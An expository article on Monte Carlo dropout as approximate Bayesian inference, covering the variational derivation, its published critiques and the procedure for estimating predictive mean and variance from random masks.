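# Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference: predictive moments and the cost of unstructured masks

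## Dropout, predictive uncertainty and Bayesian inference

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Training adjusts the weights to fit the data. Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero on each run of the network. Practitioners normally use it only during training, to keep a large network from fitting noise in its training data. In MC dropout they leave it on after training and run the same input through the network many times. They take the mean of the outputs as the prediction and the spread as a measure of its uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) named the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* and gave it a justification from Bayesian statistics, which describes unknown quantities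 with probability distributions.

### Confidence far from the training data

Gal and Ghahramani motivate the method with a sketch of a classifier with two classes and one input variable. All the training data lie in a short interval. The fitted curve continues beyond that interval, where no data constrain it, and is so high at a distant point x* that the classifier assigns class 1 a probability of 1.

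That probability comes from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores, one for each of K classes, into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\text{softmax}_k(f) = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores, and in many networks those gaps grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gaps between the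 scores grow linearly with α. If two classes have scores 2α and α, the softmax gives the first a probability of 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. For almost every starting input the top probability tends to 1, under the mild condition that no region gives two classes identical linear coefficients. Dividing all the scores by a constant "temperature", a common way to soften overconfident outputs, only delays the effect until α is larger.

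Images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but experiments show the same overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of those categories. Its top probability averaged 0.80 on the house numbers and 0.83 on blurred random noise.

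Some classifiers avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units are active only near particular training points, give almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence there. But neither method measures how well the data determine the fitted function. A softmax probability is computed from one setting of the weights, so it does not reflect other settings that would fit the training data equally well but give a different answer at x*.

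A network that predicts a quantity instead of a class usually outputs a number with no probability. Gal and Ghahramani fitted a network to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa. With dropout off, it extrapolated to an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty.

Calibration, a related but separate matter, is the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error rates. Among predictions that a calibrated classifier makes with 80 percent probability, 80 percent are right. The CIFAR-10 network was somewhat overconfident even on new images from its own ten categories, with an average top probability of 94.9 percent and an accuracy of 91.1 percent. A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar inputs may still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

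### Two kinds of uncertainty

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model produced the data. More data of the same kind reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), give an example of each. Someone who repeatedly measures a table with a ruler gets slightly different values because the markings never line up perfectly with the edge, and the hundredth reading is as noisy as the first. This uncertainty is aleatoric. The epistemic example is a classifier trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat, which fails on many cats. More pictures of cats would fix this.

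The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds jointly, gives the example of measuring an additional feature of each input, which can lower the aleatoric uncertainty of a prediction problem. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs and a given model.

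The uncertainty at x* is epistemic, and Kendall and Gal stress that an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify such inputs. A network may learn that some blurred digits are ambiguous and still extrapolate with full confidence.

### Dropout as a training method

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network with many weights learns patterns that exist only in its training sample. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) argued in *Dropout* that overfitting arises partly because units come to depend on one another, correcting each other's mistakes in ways that work only on the training data. Dropout removes units at random during training, so each unit has to be useful alongside many different combinations of other units.

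The procedure needs one number, the drop rate p, which is the probability of setting a unit to zero. Let h_j be the value of unit j in some layer. For each unit, independently of all the others, the program draws m_j, which is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p. The full set of these zeros and ones is the dropout mask. Every training example gets a fresh mask each time it comes up. In the version now usual, inverted dropout, the next layer receives

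$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{m_j\,h_j}{1-p}$$

Dividing by 1 − p compensates for the missing units, so the mean of the masked value over random masks is h_j. Its variance is h_j² p/(1 − p). At a drop rate of 0.5, each masked value is either zero or 2h_j, and its standard deviation is |h_j|; at 0.1 the standard deviation is |h_j|/3. Srivastava and colleagues mostly used an equivalent scheme that leaves the values unscaled during training and multiplies the weights by 1 − p afterwards. They and Gal and Ghahramani use p for the probability of *keeping* a unit, while Kendall and Gal use it for the probability of dropping one, as in the formula above.

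Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs, but their best classifier of house numbers used drop rates that rose from 0.1 at the input to 0.5 in the upper layers. Dropout in all layers cut its error from 3.95 to 2.55 percent.

A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, and each defines a smaller network that shares weights with the others. Training with dropout amounts to training this collection of networks, most of which are never sampled. Ideally, the final prediction would average over all of them, but the usual practice is to switch dropout off at prediction time and run the full network once. Because of the scaling, each unit in the next layer then receives the mean of what it would have received under random masks. The result only approximates the average over networks, because the mean of a nonlinear function's outputs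 generally differs from its output at the mean input.

To test the approximation, Srivastava and colleagues classified handwritten digits by averaging the predictions from k random masks. With about 50 masks, the average matched the single run with scaled weights, and with more it did slightly better, by less than one standard deviation. This is the same procedure as MC dropout, except that the experiment used only the average of the k predictions and not their disagreement.

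The same paper compares dropout with a Bayesian neural network, which averages over settings of the weights in proportion to how plausible each one is. Dropout counts all the smaller networks equally, and Srivastava and colleagues call the Bayesian weighting "the more correct approach". On a small genetics dataset of about 2,900 training examples, the Bayesian network scored 623 bits, the dropout network 567 and an ordinary network 440, where a higher score means better predicted probabilities. However, Bayesian networks are slow to train and hard to enlarge, and this one had only a few tens of units, while the dropout network had thousands.

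### Averaging over the weights

Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over the weights and updates it with the data. Write ω for all the weights of the network together and D for the training data. (A p followed by brackets denotes a probability or probability density; the drop rate p stands alone.) The prior p(ω) expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and a common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | ω) is the probability of the observed targets, given their inputs, if the weights are ω. For classification it is the product of the softmax probabilities of the correct classes. For regression, the prediction of a quantity, it usually comes from a normal distribution centred on the network's output, with a variance that stands for the noise in the data. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the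 distribution over the weights given the data:

$$p(\omega \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid \omega)\,p(\omega)\,d\omega$$

The denominator p(D), called the evidence, makes the posterior sum to 1. For a new input x*, the distribution of the unknown output y* is then the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\,p(\omega \mid D)\,d\omega$$

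In the integral, p(y* | x*, ω) is the network's prediction for one setting ω of its weights, and p(ω | D) is the posterior density of that setting given the data D. The integral adds up the product of the two over all possible settings. Aleatoric uncertainty enters through the first factor and epistemic uncertainty through the second.

This average gives a sensible prediction at x*. Suppose two groups of weight settings fit the training data equally well and each holds half of the posterior probability. At x*, one group gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. Any single network from either group makes a nearly certain prediction, but the average probability is 0.5.

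Both integrals are intractable for a large network. Each weight adds a dimension to the space of integration, so a grid with only ten values per weight would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points for a network of a thousand weights, with a pass through the training data at every point. Modern networks have millions of weights or far more. The integrals also have no closed form, because the network's output depends on ω through successive layers of nonlinear functions. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample plausible weight settings more often than implausible ones and approach the exact posterior if they run long enough, but they tend to be slow on large models and datasets.

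Deep ensembles are a cruder method, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed as a non-Bayesian alternative in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They trained several copies of a network from different random starting weights, averaged the copies' predictions and used the result to estimate uncertainty. Five copies is typical, according to Valdenegro-Toro, and each needs its own training run.

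### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the impossible integral with an optimisation problem, the kind of problem that neural network software handles well. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, review the general method. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions over the weights, q(ω), and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

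$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega \mid D)\big) = \int q(\omega)\,\log\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega \mid D)}\,d\omega$$

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. As it stands it is useless for the search, because it contains the posterior, and the posterior contains the evidence. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior, however, brings the evidence out as a separate term:

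$$\log p(D) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega \mid D)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(\omega)}\big[\log p(D \mid \omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The left side of the first equation, log p(D), does not depend on q, so maximising the first term on the right is equivalent to minimising the second, a KL divergence. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the first term cannot exceed log p(D) and is therefore called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). All its quantities can be calculated or estimated by sampling. Its first part, an average over weights drawn from q, favours distributions whose weights explain the data, and its second part penalises distributions that are far from the prior. The q that maximises the ELBO, called the variational distribution, then replaces the posterior in the predictive integral.

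Variational inference has two weaknesses that affect uncertainty estimates. First, the ELBO does not show how close q is to the posterior, because the evidence is unknown, and if the chosen family contains nothing like the posterior, even its best member may be a poor match. Second, the direction of the KL divergence introduces a bias. The divergence weights every discrepancy by q, so it penalizes q heavily for covering settings that the posterior rules out and only lightly for omitting settings that the posterior allows. Blei and colleagues note that variational inference generally underestimates the posterior variance for this reason, though they add that this does not necessarily make its predictions worse.

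In MC dropout, the random masks define a distribution q over the network's weights. Ordinary dropout training then carries out variational inference, and running the trained network a few dozen times with fresh masks samples from the approximate posterior predictive distribution. However, the masks drop every unit independently and at the same rate, whether or not the prediction depends on that unit, so the spread of the outputs may reflect damage from the masks more than uncertainty left by the data.

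## How training with dropout becomes approximate Bayesian inference

Gal and Ghahramani justify MC dropout by an algebraic comparison. They chose a family of distributions q over the weights, wrote out its ELBO, and found that the terms match those of the loss that practitioners already minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay. Weight decay is a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. The 2016 paper summarises the argument, and Gal and Ghahramani derive it in full from four premises in a long appendix.

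### Premise 1: each mask is a draw from q

A unit affects the next layer only through one column of the next weight matrix. Suppose a layer has values h_1, …, h_n and the next weight matrix M has columns μ_1, …, μ_n. Apart from a constant called the bias, the next layer receives the sum of the products μ_j h_j. Setting h_j to zero removes one product from this sum, and so does setting the whole column μ_j to zero. Write z_j for the mask entry of unit j (m_j in the formula for inverted dropout above). Then

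$$M\,(z \odot h) = \big(M\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\big)\,h, \qquad W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and diag(z) is the matrix with z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A fixed matrix whose input units vanish at random is therefore the same thing as a random matrix W whose columns vanish at random. The distribution of these random matrices, over all layers together, is q(ω). In a layer of two units with a drop rate of 0.1, W equals M with probability 0.81, lacks one particular column with probability 0.09 and the other with probability 0.09, and is all zeros with probability 0.01.

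Because of the scaling in inverted dropout, the stored weights are (1 − p)M. The biases have no masks, and each has a single value under q.

This premise is an exact identity, and it shows how rigid q is. Training changes M but not the drop rate p, so it can't adjust the spread of q independently of M. Each column j is either μ_j or zero, so it varies more when μ_j is larger.

### Premise 2: one mask per example estimates the likelihood term

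The first part of the ELBO is the average log-likelihood of the data under weights drawn from q. If the training examples are independent given the weights, it splits into a sum over the N examples. Each term is an average over every possible mask, which is too many to compute, so Gal and Ghahramani replace it with the value for a single random mask:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \omega)\big] = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\big] \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\omega_n), \qquad \hat\omega_n \sim q$$

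The estimate from a single mask is noisy but unbiased. Suppose the log-likelihood of one example is −1 when a certain unit is present and −5 when it is missing, and the drop rate is 0.1. The true average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4. A single mask gives −1 or −5, but the average over many draws approaches −1.4. The gradient with respect to M is also unbiased, because the mask probabilities do not depend on M. Gradient descent in small steps works despite this noise, just as it works despite the noise from using a small random batch of examples at each step.

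Ordinary dropout training also uses one fresh mask per example, so it computes exactly this estimate. In regression with Gaussian noise of precision τ (variance 1/τ), each log-likelihood equals −(τ/2)‖y_n − ŷ_n‖² plus a constant, where ŷ_n is the output of the masked network. Apart from sign, scale and additive constants, the log-likelihoods for regression and classification are the standard training losses.

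### Premise 3: the divergence from the prior becomes weight decay

The second part of the ELBO is the KL divergence between q and the prior. Gal and Ghahramani use a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1/l for each weight. They call l the prior length-scale, because a large l favours small weights and hence functions that vary slowly. To calculate the divergence they blur each of the two possible values of a column into a narrow normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

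$$q(w_j) = (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_j, \sigma^2 I) + p\,\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The divergence of such a mixture from a normal prior has no closed form. If the two bumps hardly overlap, however, it is close to the average of their separate divergences, less the entropy H of the choice between them. For a column with d entries,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w_j)\,\|\,p(w_j)\big) \approx \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2}\,\|\mu_j\|^2 + \frac{d}{2}\big(l^2\sigma^2 - \log (l^2\sigma^2) - 1\big) - H$$

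Only the first term depends on M. Its sum over columns is weight decay with a coefficient of (1 − p)l²/2. The factor 1 − p appears because a column adds to the penalty only when it is present. H depends only on the drop rate p, so it matters only if we want to learn p from the same objective.

Gal and Ghahramani then set σ to the rounding precision of the computer, about 10⁻³³ in quadruple precision. The computer treats the blur as zero, so the sampled weights are again M diag(z). The middle term grows to about 76 per weight, but it is the same for every M, so it does not affect training.

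In real dropout, σ is exactly zero, and Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) pointed out in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the KL divergence is then undefined. KL(q ‖ p) exists only if q gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under p. A normal prior and the posterior it leads to both give zero probability to any single point, but dropout's q puts all its probability on finitely many points. The divergence is therefore undefined for every M, so the ELBO cannot be used to rank one M above another. Blurring the points avoids this only by replacing q with a slightly different distribution. Gal's doctoral thesis proposed moving both q and the prior onto a finite grid of numbers instead, as a computer does anyway.

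Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same objective. As the blur shrinks or the grid becomes finer, the divergence grows without limit, but it grows by an amount s_n that is the same for every q of this kind. Once s_n is subtracted, the rest converges to what they call the quasi-KL divergence:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_n\,\|\,p_n\big) - s_n\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega)}\right] = \mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

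Here q(ω) is the probability of a point and p(ω) is the prior density at that point. For dropout, the average of log q(ω) is a constant that depends only on the drop rates. The average of −log p(ω) is (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M, plus a constant. Weight decay therefore follows exactly. The appendix's argument that the bumps do not overlap relied on wide layers and randomly scattered column means. Neither assumption is needed in the limit.

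The repair keeps the training procedure intact, since the gradients are the ones that practitioners already use, but it loses some of what variational inference normally offers. The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, and the resulting objective is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence. Its upper limit depends on how much density lies at the points that q can reach. Comparing priors by this objective may therefore select the one that best suits the dropout points, even if the data favour another. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why practitioners usually have to tune such settings on held-out data.

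They also left open whether the best q under this objective is a sensible approximation of the posterior. Putting the posterior in place of the prior shows what the objective rewards:

$$\mathrm{QKL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\omega \mid D)\big) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\omega \mid D)\big]$$

Dropout training looks for an M whose masked versions have, on average, a high log posterior density. Because only the density at those points counts, training can favor a tall, narrow peak over a broad region that holds much more probability.

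Hron and colleagues studied a simpler case, approximating a normal distribution in several dimensions by one confined to fewer dimensions. The optimal solution was principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of largest variance. If a two-dimensional normal has variances of 4 and 1 along its main axes, the best approximation on a line keeps the correct variance of 4 along the first axis but assigns no uncertainty to the second.

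Gaussian dropout, which multiplies activations by normally distributed noise instead of zeros and ones, has a separate problem. In 2015, Kingma, Salimans and Welling interpreted it as variational inference with a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w| and integrates to infinity. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) shows that the posterior generally integrates to infinity too, because the likelihood is usually positive at w = 0, where the prior has infinite mass, so there is no proper posterior to approximate. Cutting the prior off at finite bounds does not help. In a logistic regression with one weight, Hron and colleagues could make the posterior mean tend to zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how they widened the bounds. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) replaces the log-uniform prior with a two-level prior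 that keeps the divergence finite. Ordinary dropout with zeros and ones uses a normal prior and has a proper posterior, so its difficulty lies only in the approximating distribution q.

### Premise 4: the sum is the ordinary dropout loss

Adding the two parts, changing the sign and dividing by τN gives the quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{-\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\omega_n)}{\tau} + \sum_{i} \frac{(1-p_i)\,l^2}{2\tau N}\,\|M_i\|^2 + \text{bias penalty}$$

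The index i runs over the layers, and ‖M_i‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M_i. The bias penalty has the same form without the factor 1 − p_i. In regression the first term is half the mean squared error plus a constant. The whole expression therefore equals the usual dropout loss with a weight-decay coefficient λ_i for each layer, provided that

$$\lambda_i = \frac{(1-p_i)\,l^2}{2\tau N}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \tau = \frac{(1-p_i)\,l^2}{2N\lambda_i}$$

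These formulas apply to M. For the weights that inverted dropout stores, which are (1 − p_i)M_i, the matching coefficient is l²/(2τN(1 − p_i)).

Any positive λ satisfies the condition for some pair of l and τ, so choosing λ for accuracy also means choosing a prior and a noise level. With 1,000 examples, a drop rate of 0.1, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the noise precision is 4.5, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.47. If the dataset doubles and λ stays the same, the precision falls to 2.25 and the standard deviation rises to 0.67. The noise in the data has not changed, so either λ should have been reduced or the prior has implicitly changed.

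Classification has no noise precision to adjust. Gal and Ghahramani set τ to 1, so λ determines the prior for a given dataset size and drop rate. A network trained on 50,000 images with a drop rate of 0.5 and λ = 0.0005 has l = 10, which gives every weight a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Using a single λ for all layers also implies different priors in layers with different drop rates.

Given the four premises, ordinary dropout training fits q to the posterior in the quasi-KL sense, and each stochastic forward pass uses one set of weights drawn from q.

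### Conditions

The derivation covers networks trained with weight decay and dropout before every weight matrix, with the same masks and dropout rates used in training and prediction. Many networks used in practice meet only some of these conditions.

If a layer has no dropout, its weights are not random under q. Gal and Ghahramani describe a network with dropout in only some layers as a mixture of Bayesian layers and layers with MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimates, the single most probable weight values. Such networks are common in image processing, where designers often omit dropout after convolutional layers because dropout there lowers accuracy. Gal and Ghahramani's own digit classifier had dropout only before its last layer, so its uncertainty estimates covered that layer's weights but not the features feeding into it.

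Without weight decay, l is zero and the prior is flat over all weights. This prior has no finite integral, and the posterior may not have one either. Training without dropout breaks the second premise, because the loss never averaged over masks and M was not fitted to them. This is usually the case when someone turns on dropout in a network that is already trained.

Applying dropout before *every* weight matrix means masking the input variables too. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a network of any depth with masked input variables cannot have small variance at both of two inputs whose mean predictions differ substantially. For example, a network with one input variable and a drop rate of 0.1 loses that variable in a tenth of the passes, and its average output c in those passes is the same for every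 x. If the mean predictions at two inputs are 0 and 10, c is at least 5 away from one of them. The standard deviation at that input is then at least 1.67, however much data the network has seen there. Practitioners often leave the input variables unmasked, which avoids the problem but makes the first weight matrix a point estimate.

### What deep Gaussian processes add

Gal and Ghahramani state their result in terms of deep Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its covariance function specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next.

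The construction starts from the covariance function

$$K(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\; s(w^\top x + b)\; s(w^\top x' + b)\; dw\, db$$

where s is the nonlinear function of the network's units. Gal and Ghahramani estimate the integral by averaging over H random draws of w and b. A Gaussian process with the estimated covariance is the same as a network with one hidden layer of H units, in which the draws are the hidden weights and the output weights have normal priors:

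$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_{k=1}^{H} v_k\, s(w_k^\top x + b_k), \qquad v_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

For fixed w_k and b_k, this f is a Gaussian process with exactly the estimated covariance. To add further layers, the derivation uses a different covariance function and estimates its integral with a single random draw, because this reproduces the weight matrices of an ordinary network. One draw estimates an integral very roughly, so the posterior approximated under the four premises is best described as that of a finite Bayesian neural network.

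The link helps to interpret the settings because each combination of nonlinear function and prior corresponds to a covariance function, which determines how uncertainty behaves away from the data. Gal and Ghahramani use this link to explain why, on the carbon dioxide measurements, uncertainty kept growing beyond the data in a ReLU network but stayed bounded in a network of tanh units, whose outputs level off.

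The derivation does not depend on the link to Gaussian processes, because its four premises require only a network with normal priors on its weights. Gal and Ghahramani note in the appendix that the result can be read as variational inference in such a network. Their companion paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015), relies on this reading because convolutional networks need not have a Gaussian process counterpart.

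The link to Gaussian processes also does not guarantee that a dropout network will behave as well as they do. The 2016 paper calls a dropout network "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" of a deep Gaussian process, and the approximation may be poor. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) compared MC dropout with Gaussian processes on small regression problems. The variance of the Gaussian processes grew away from the data, while the variance of MC dropout hardly grew. They concluded that their results do not support the equivalence in practice.

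### Point masses over weights and moments of predictions

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, examined q in a problem small enough to solve exactly. Their model was a weighted sum of ten bump-shaped functions with regularly spaced centres. They drew the ten true weights from a standard normal distribution, generated noisy observations and gave every method the noise level. The exact posterior is a normal distribution with a known formula.

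With ten weights there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, so q consists of 1,024 points. One is the fitted weight vector, and the others are copies of it with some entries set to zero. None coincided with the true weights, so q gave the true model zero probability, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to q was infinite. Normal approximations fitted by variational inference had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2. The exact posterior has only one peak, so Le Folgoc and colleagues attribute the many peaks of MC dropout's predictions to the design of the masks rather than the data.

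The zero probability is weaker evidence than it seems, because any finite set of weight settings gives the true weights zero probability, including a deep ensemble, a set of samples from the exact posterior, and the MAP estimate. The dropout points differ in their arrangement. Samples from the posterior concentrate where it has most of its mass, and drawing more of them approximates it better. The 1,024 dropout points are always one fitted vector and its projections onto the coordinate axes and planes, wherever the posterior mass lies.

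In this regression the arrangement also spoils the predictive variance. The variance of the prediction over masks is

$$\mathrm{Var}_q[f(x)] = (1-p)\,p\,\sum_{k=1}^{10} \hat\theta_k^{\,2}\,B_k(x)^2$$

where θ̂_k is the fitted weight of bump k and B_k(x) is the height of that bump at x. Consider a bump with no observations anywhere near it. Weight decay pulls its fitted weight to zero, so it contributes no variance. Under the exact posterior this weight keeps its full prior variance of 1, since the data say nothing about it. Dropout thus assigns the least uncertainty exactly where the data are missing.

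A poor approximate posterior q over the weights does not always produce poor predictive moments. Foong and colleagues note that the distribution over weights matters only through the predictions it implies, and that very different distributions can imply the same mean and variance. They then ask which mean and variance functions MC dropout can produce when it does not mask the inputs.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the variance is a sum of squared unit values with positive coefficients, as in the ten-bump regression. Each unit's value is zero on one side of a boundary and grows linearly on the other, so its square is a convex function of the input. The variance is therefore convex too, and between two points it can never exceed the larger of its values at those points. No M, prior or training method can make such a network more uncertain between two clusters of data than at both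 clusters. The exact posterior of the same network is more uncertain in the gap, as Foong and colleagues confirmed with long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs.

With two hidden layers, the restriction disappears. For any drop rate p strictly between 0 and 1, some network has an MC dropout mean and variance as close as desired to any chosen pair of continuous functions on a bounded region, as long as the variance function is never negative. In the proof, two units in the last hidden layer have the same value v(x), and the output adds one and subtracts the other. They cancel when both survive or both drop out. When only one drops out, the output moves up or down by v(x). Together they contribute nothing to the mean and 2p(1 − p)v(x)² to the variance, so the network can produce any desired variance by computing the right v(x). Many duplicate units elsewhere average out the unwanted noise from the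 masks. A distribution on isolated points can thus have the right predictive mean and variance.

However, training does not particularly favor such networks. The loss contains no term for the variance at inputs without data, and at the training points a pair of units that cancel each other only adds noise. Foong and colleagues started variational training from solutions that already had suitable uncertainty in the gap, and further training removed it. They concluded that the objective is at least partly responsible. The four premises therefore do not establish whether the moments are good, and only experiments can determine this for a given network.

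### Dropout as a prior

Le Folgoc and colleagues also argue that MC dropout changes the model instead of approximating its posterior. Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, worked this reading out in detail. They treat the masks as part of the prior. Each weight has a normal prior with variance σ_0², and each unit has a switch that is off with probability p. The weight that the network actually uses is the product of the two, and its prior is

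$$p(w) = (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(w;\,0,\,\sigma_0^2) + p\,\delta_0(w)$$

where δ_0 puts all its probability on zero. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior and use it to select variables in regression. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) had already noted the connection, and traces the same construction in linear regression to a 1998 paper by Kuo and Mallick, which predates dropout by more than a decade. All the weights that leave a unit share one switch, so the prior expresses a belief that some units are irrelevant altogether. The equivalence is exact and holds for any architecture.

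Training with dropout searches for the most probable weights after averaging over the dropout masks. It does so only approximately, because it averages the log-likelihood over masks, whereas the correct objective takes the logarithm of the average likelihood. Suppose two equally likely masks give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The logarithm of the average is log 0.5 = −0.69, while the average of the logarithms is −1.20. The dropout loss penalizes the failing mask much more heavily, so it pushes all masks towards agreement on the training data.

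Nalisnick and colleagues tried objectives that weight the masks by how well they explain each example, which brings the loss closer to the correct one. On seven small regression datasets, the standard weighting gave the best test log-likelihood on five, and a variant that weights masks by rank gave the lowest error on five. On a building energy dataset, the error fell from 1.09 with dropout to 0.97 with the standard weighting and 0.83 with ranks. They took the dropout figures from Gal and Ghahramani's published results instead of rerunning the experiments, so other differences in training may account for part of the gain.

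The two readings lead to the same loss, apart from a factor of 1 − p in the weight decay that only changes the implied width of the prior, so no training experiment can tell them apart. They differ in what the spread of the outputs means. Under the variational reading, the masks sample from an approximate posterior. Under the prior reading, which Le Folgoc and colleagues formalize, the weights are a single point estimate and the masks come from their prior, which the data never update.

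Interpreting dropout as a prior avoids some objections to interpreting it as a posterior. It needs no KL divergence between a set of points and a continuous distribution, and it explains why the drop rate stays fixed as data accumulate, which is normal for a prior but odd for a posterior. Nalisnick and colleagues count both as advantages. But this interpretation also removes the reason for calling the spread across masks posterior uncertainty, so it supports dropout as a training method better than it supports MC dropout as a measure of model uncertainty.

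Reviews disagree about how to interpret MC dropout. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) accepts that MC dropout changes the model and says it cannot provide valid posterior uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) keeps the variational account, but describes the approximate posterior as random masks multiplied by "point-estimated weight matrices", the same object as in the prior reading.

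A full Bayesian treatment of the switches would calculate the probability that each unit is on given the data. Kuo and Mallick wanted these probabilities because they show which variables matter. A unit that is clearly needed for good predictions would have a probability near 1 and almost never drop out, but in MC dropout it still drops out at rate p.

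## Estimating the predictive mean and variance from random masks

MC dropout works with any network that someone has already trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani treat each stochastic forward pass as a prediction from one set of weights drawn from q, so T passes provide T samples for estimating the mean and variance of the prediction. For one input x*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put every layer in evaluation mode, the setting for making predictions, which turns dropout off.
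2. Turn dropout back on in the layers that had it during training, at the same drop rates.
3. Run x* through the network with fresh masks and store the output.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are T outputs.
5. Calculate the mean and variance of the outputs. In regression, add the variance of the noise.

Evaluation mode matters because other layers besides dropout also behave differently in training. Batch normalisation layers rescale activations using the mean and variance of the current batch during training, but use stored averages in prediction. If batch normalisation layers stay in training mode, the output for x* depends on the other inputs in the batch, and its spread no longer comes from the masks alone.

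T passes need T times as much computation as one, but they do not depend on one another, so Gal and Ghahramani point out that a computer able to run them all at once takes no longer than it does for a single pass. Layers before the first dropout layer produce the same values on every pass, so they need to run only once. In a network with dropout only before its last layer, a hundred passes therefore need little more computation than one.

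### Mean and variance in regression

Let ŷ_t be the output of pass t. The estimates for a single output variable are

$$\mathbb{E}[y^*] \approx m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[y^*] \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2} - m^2$$

The last two terms together are the variance of the T outputs, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The first is the variance of the observation noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. These variances add because the model treats an observation as the network's output plus independent noise. With several output variables, the outputs' covariance matrix replaces their variance, and the noise variance is added to its diagonal.

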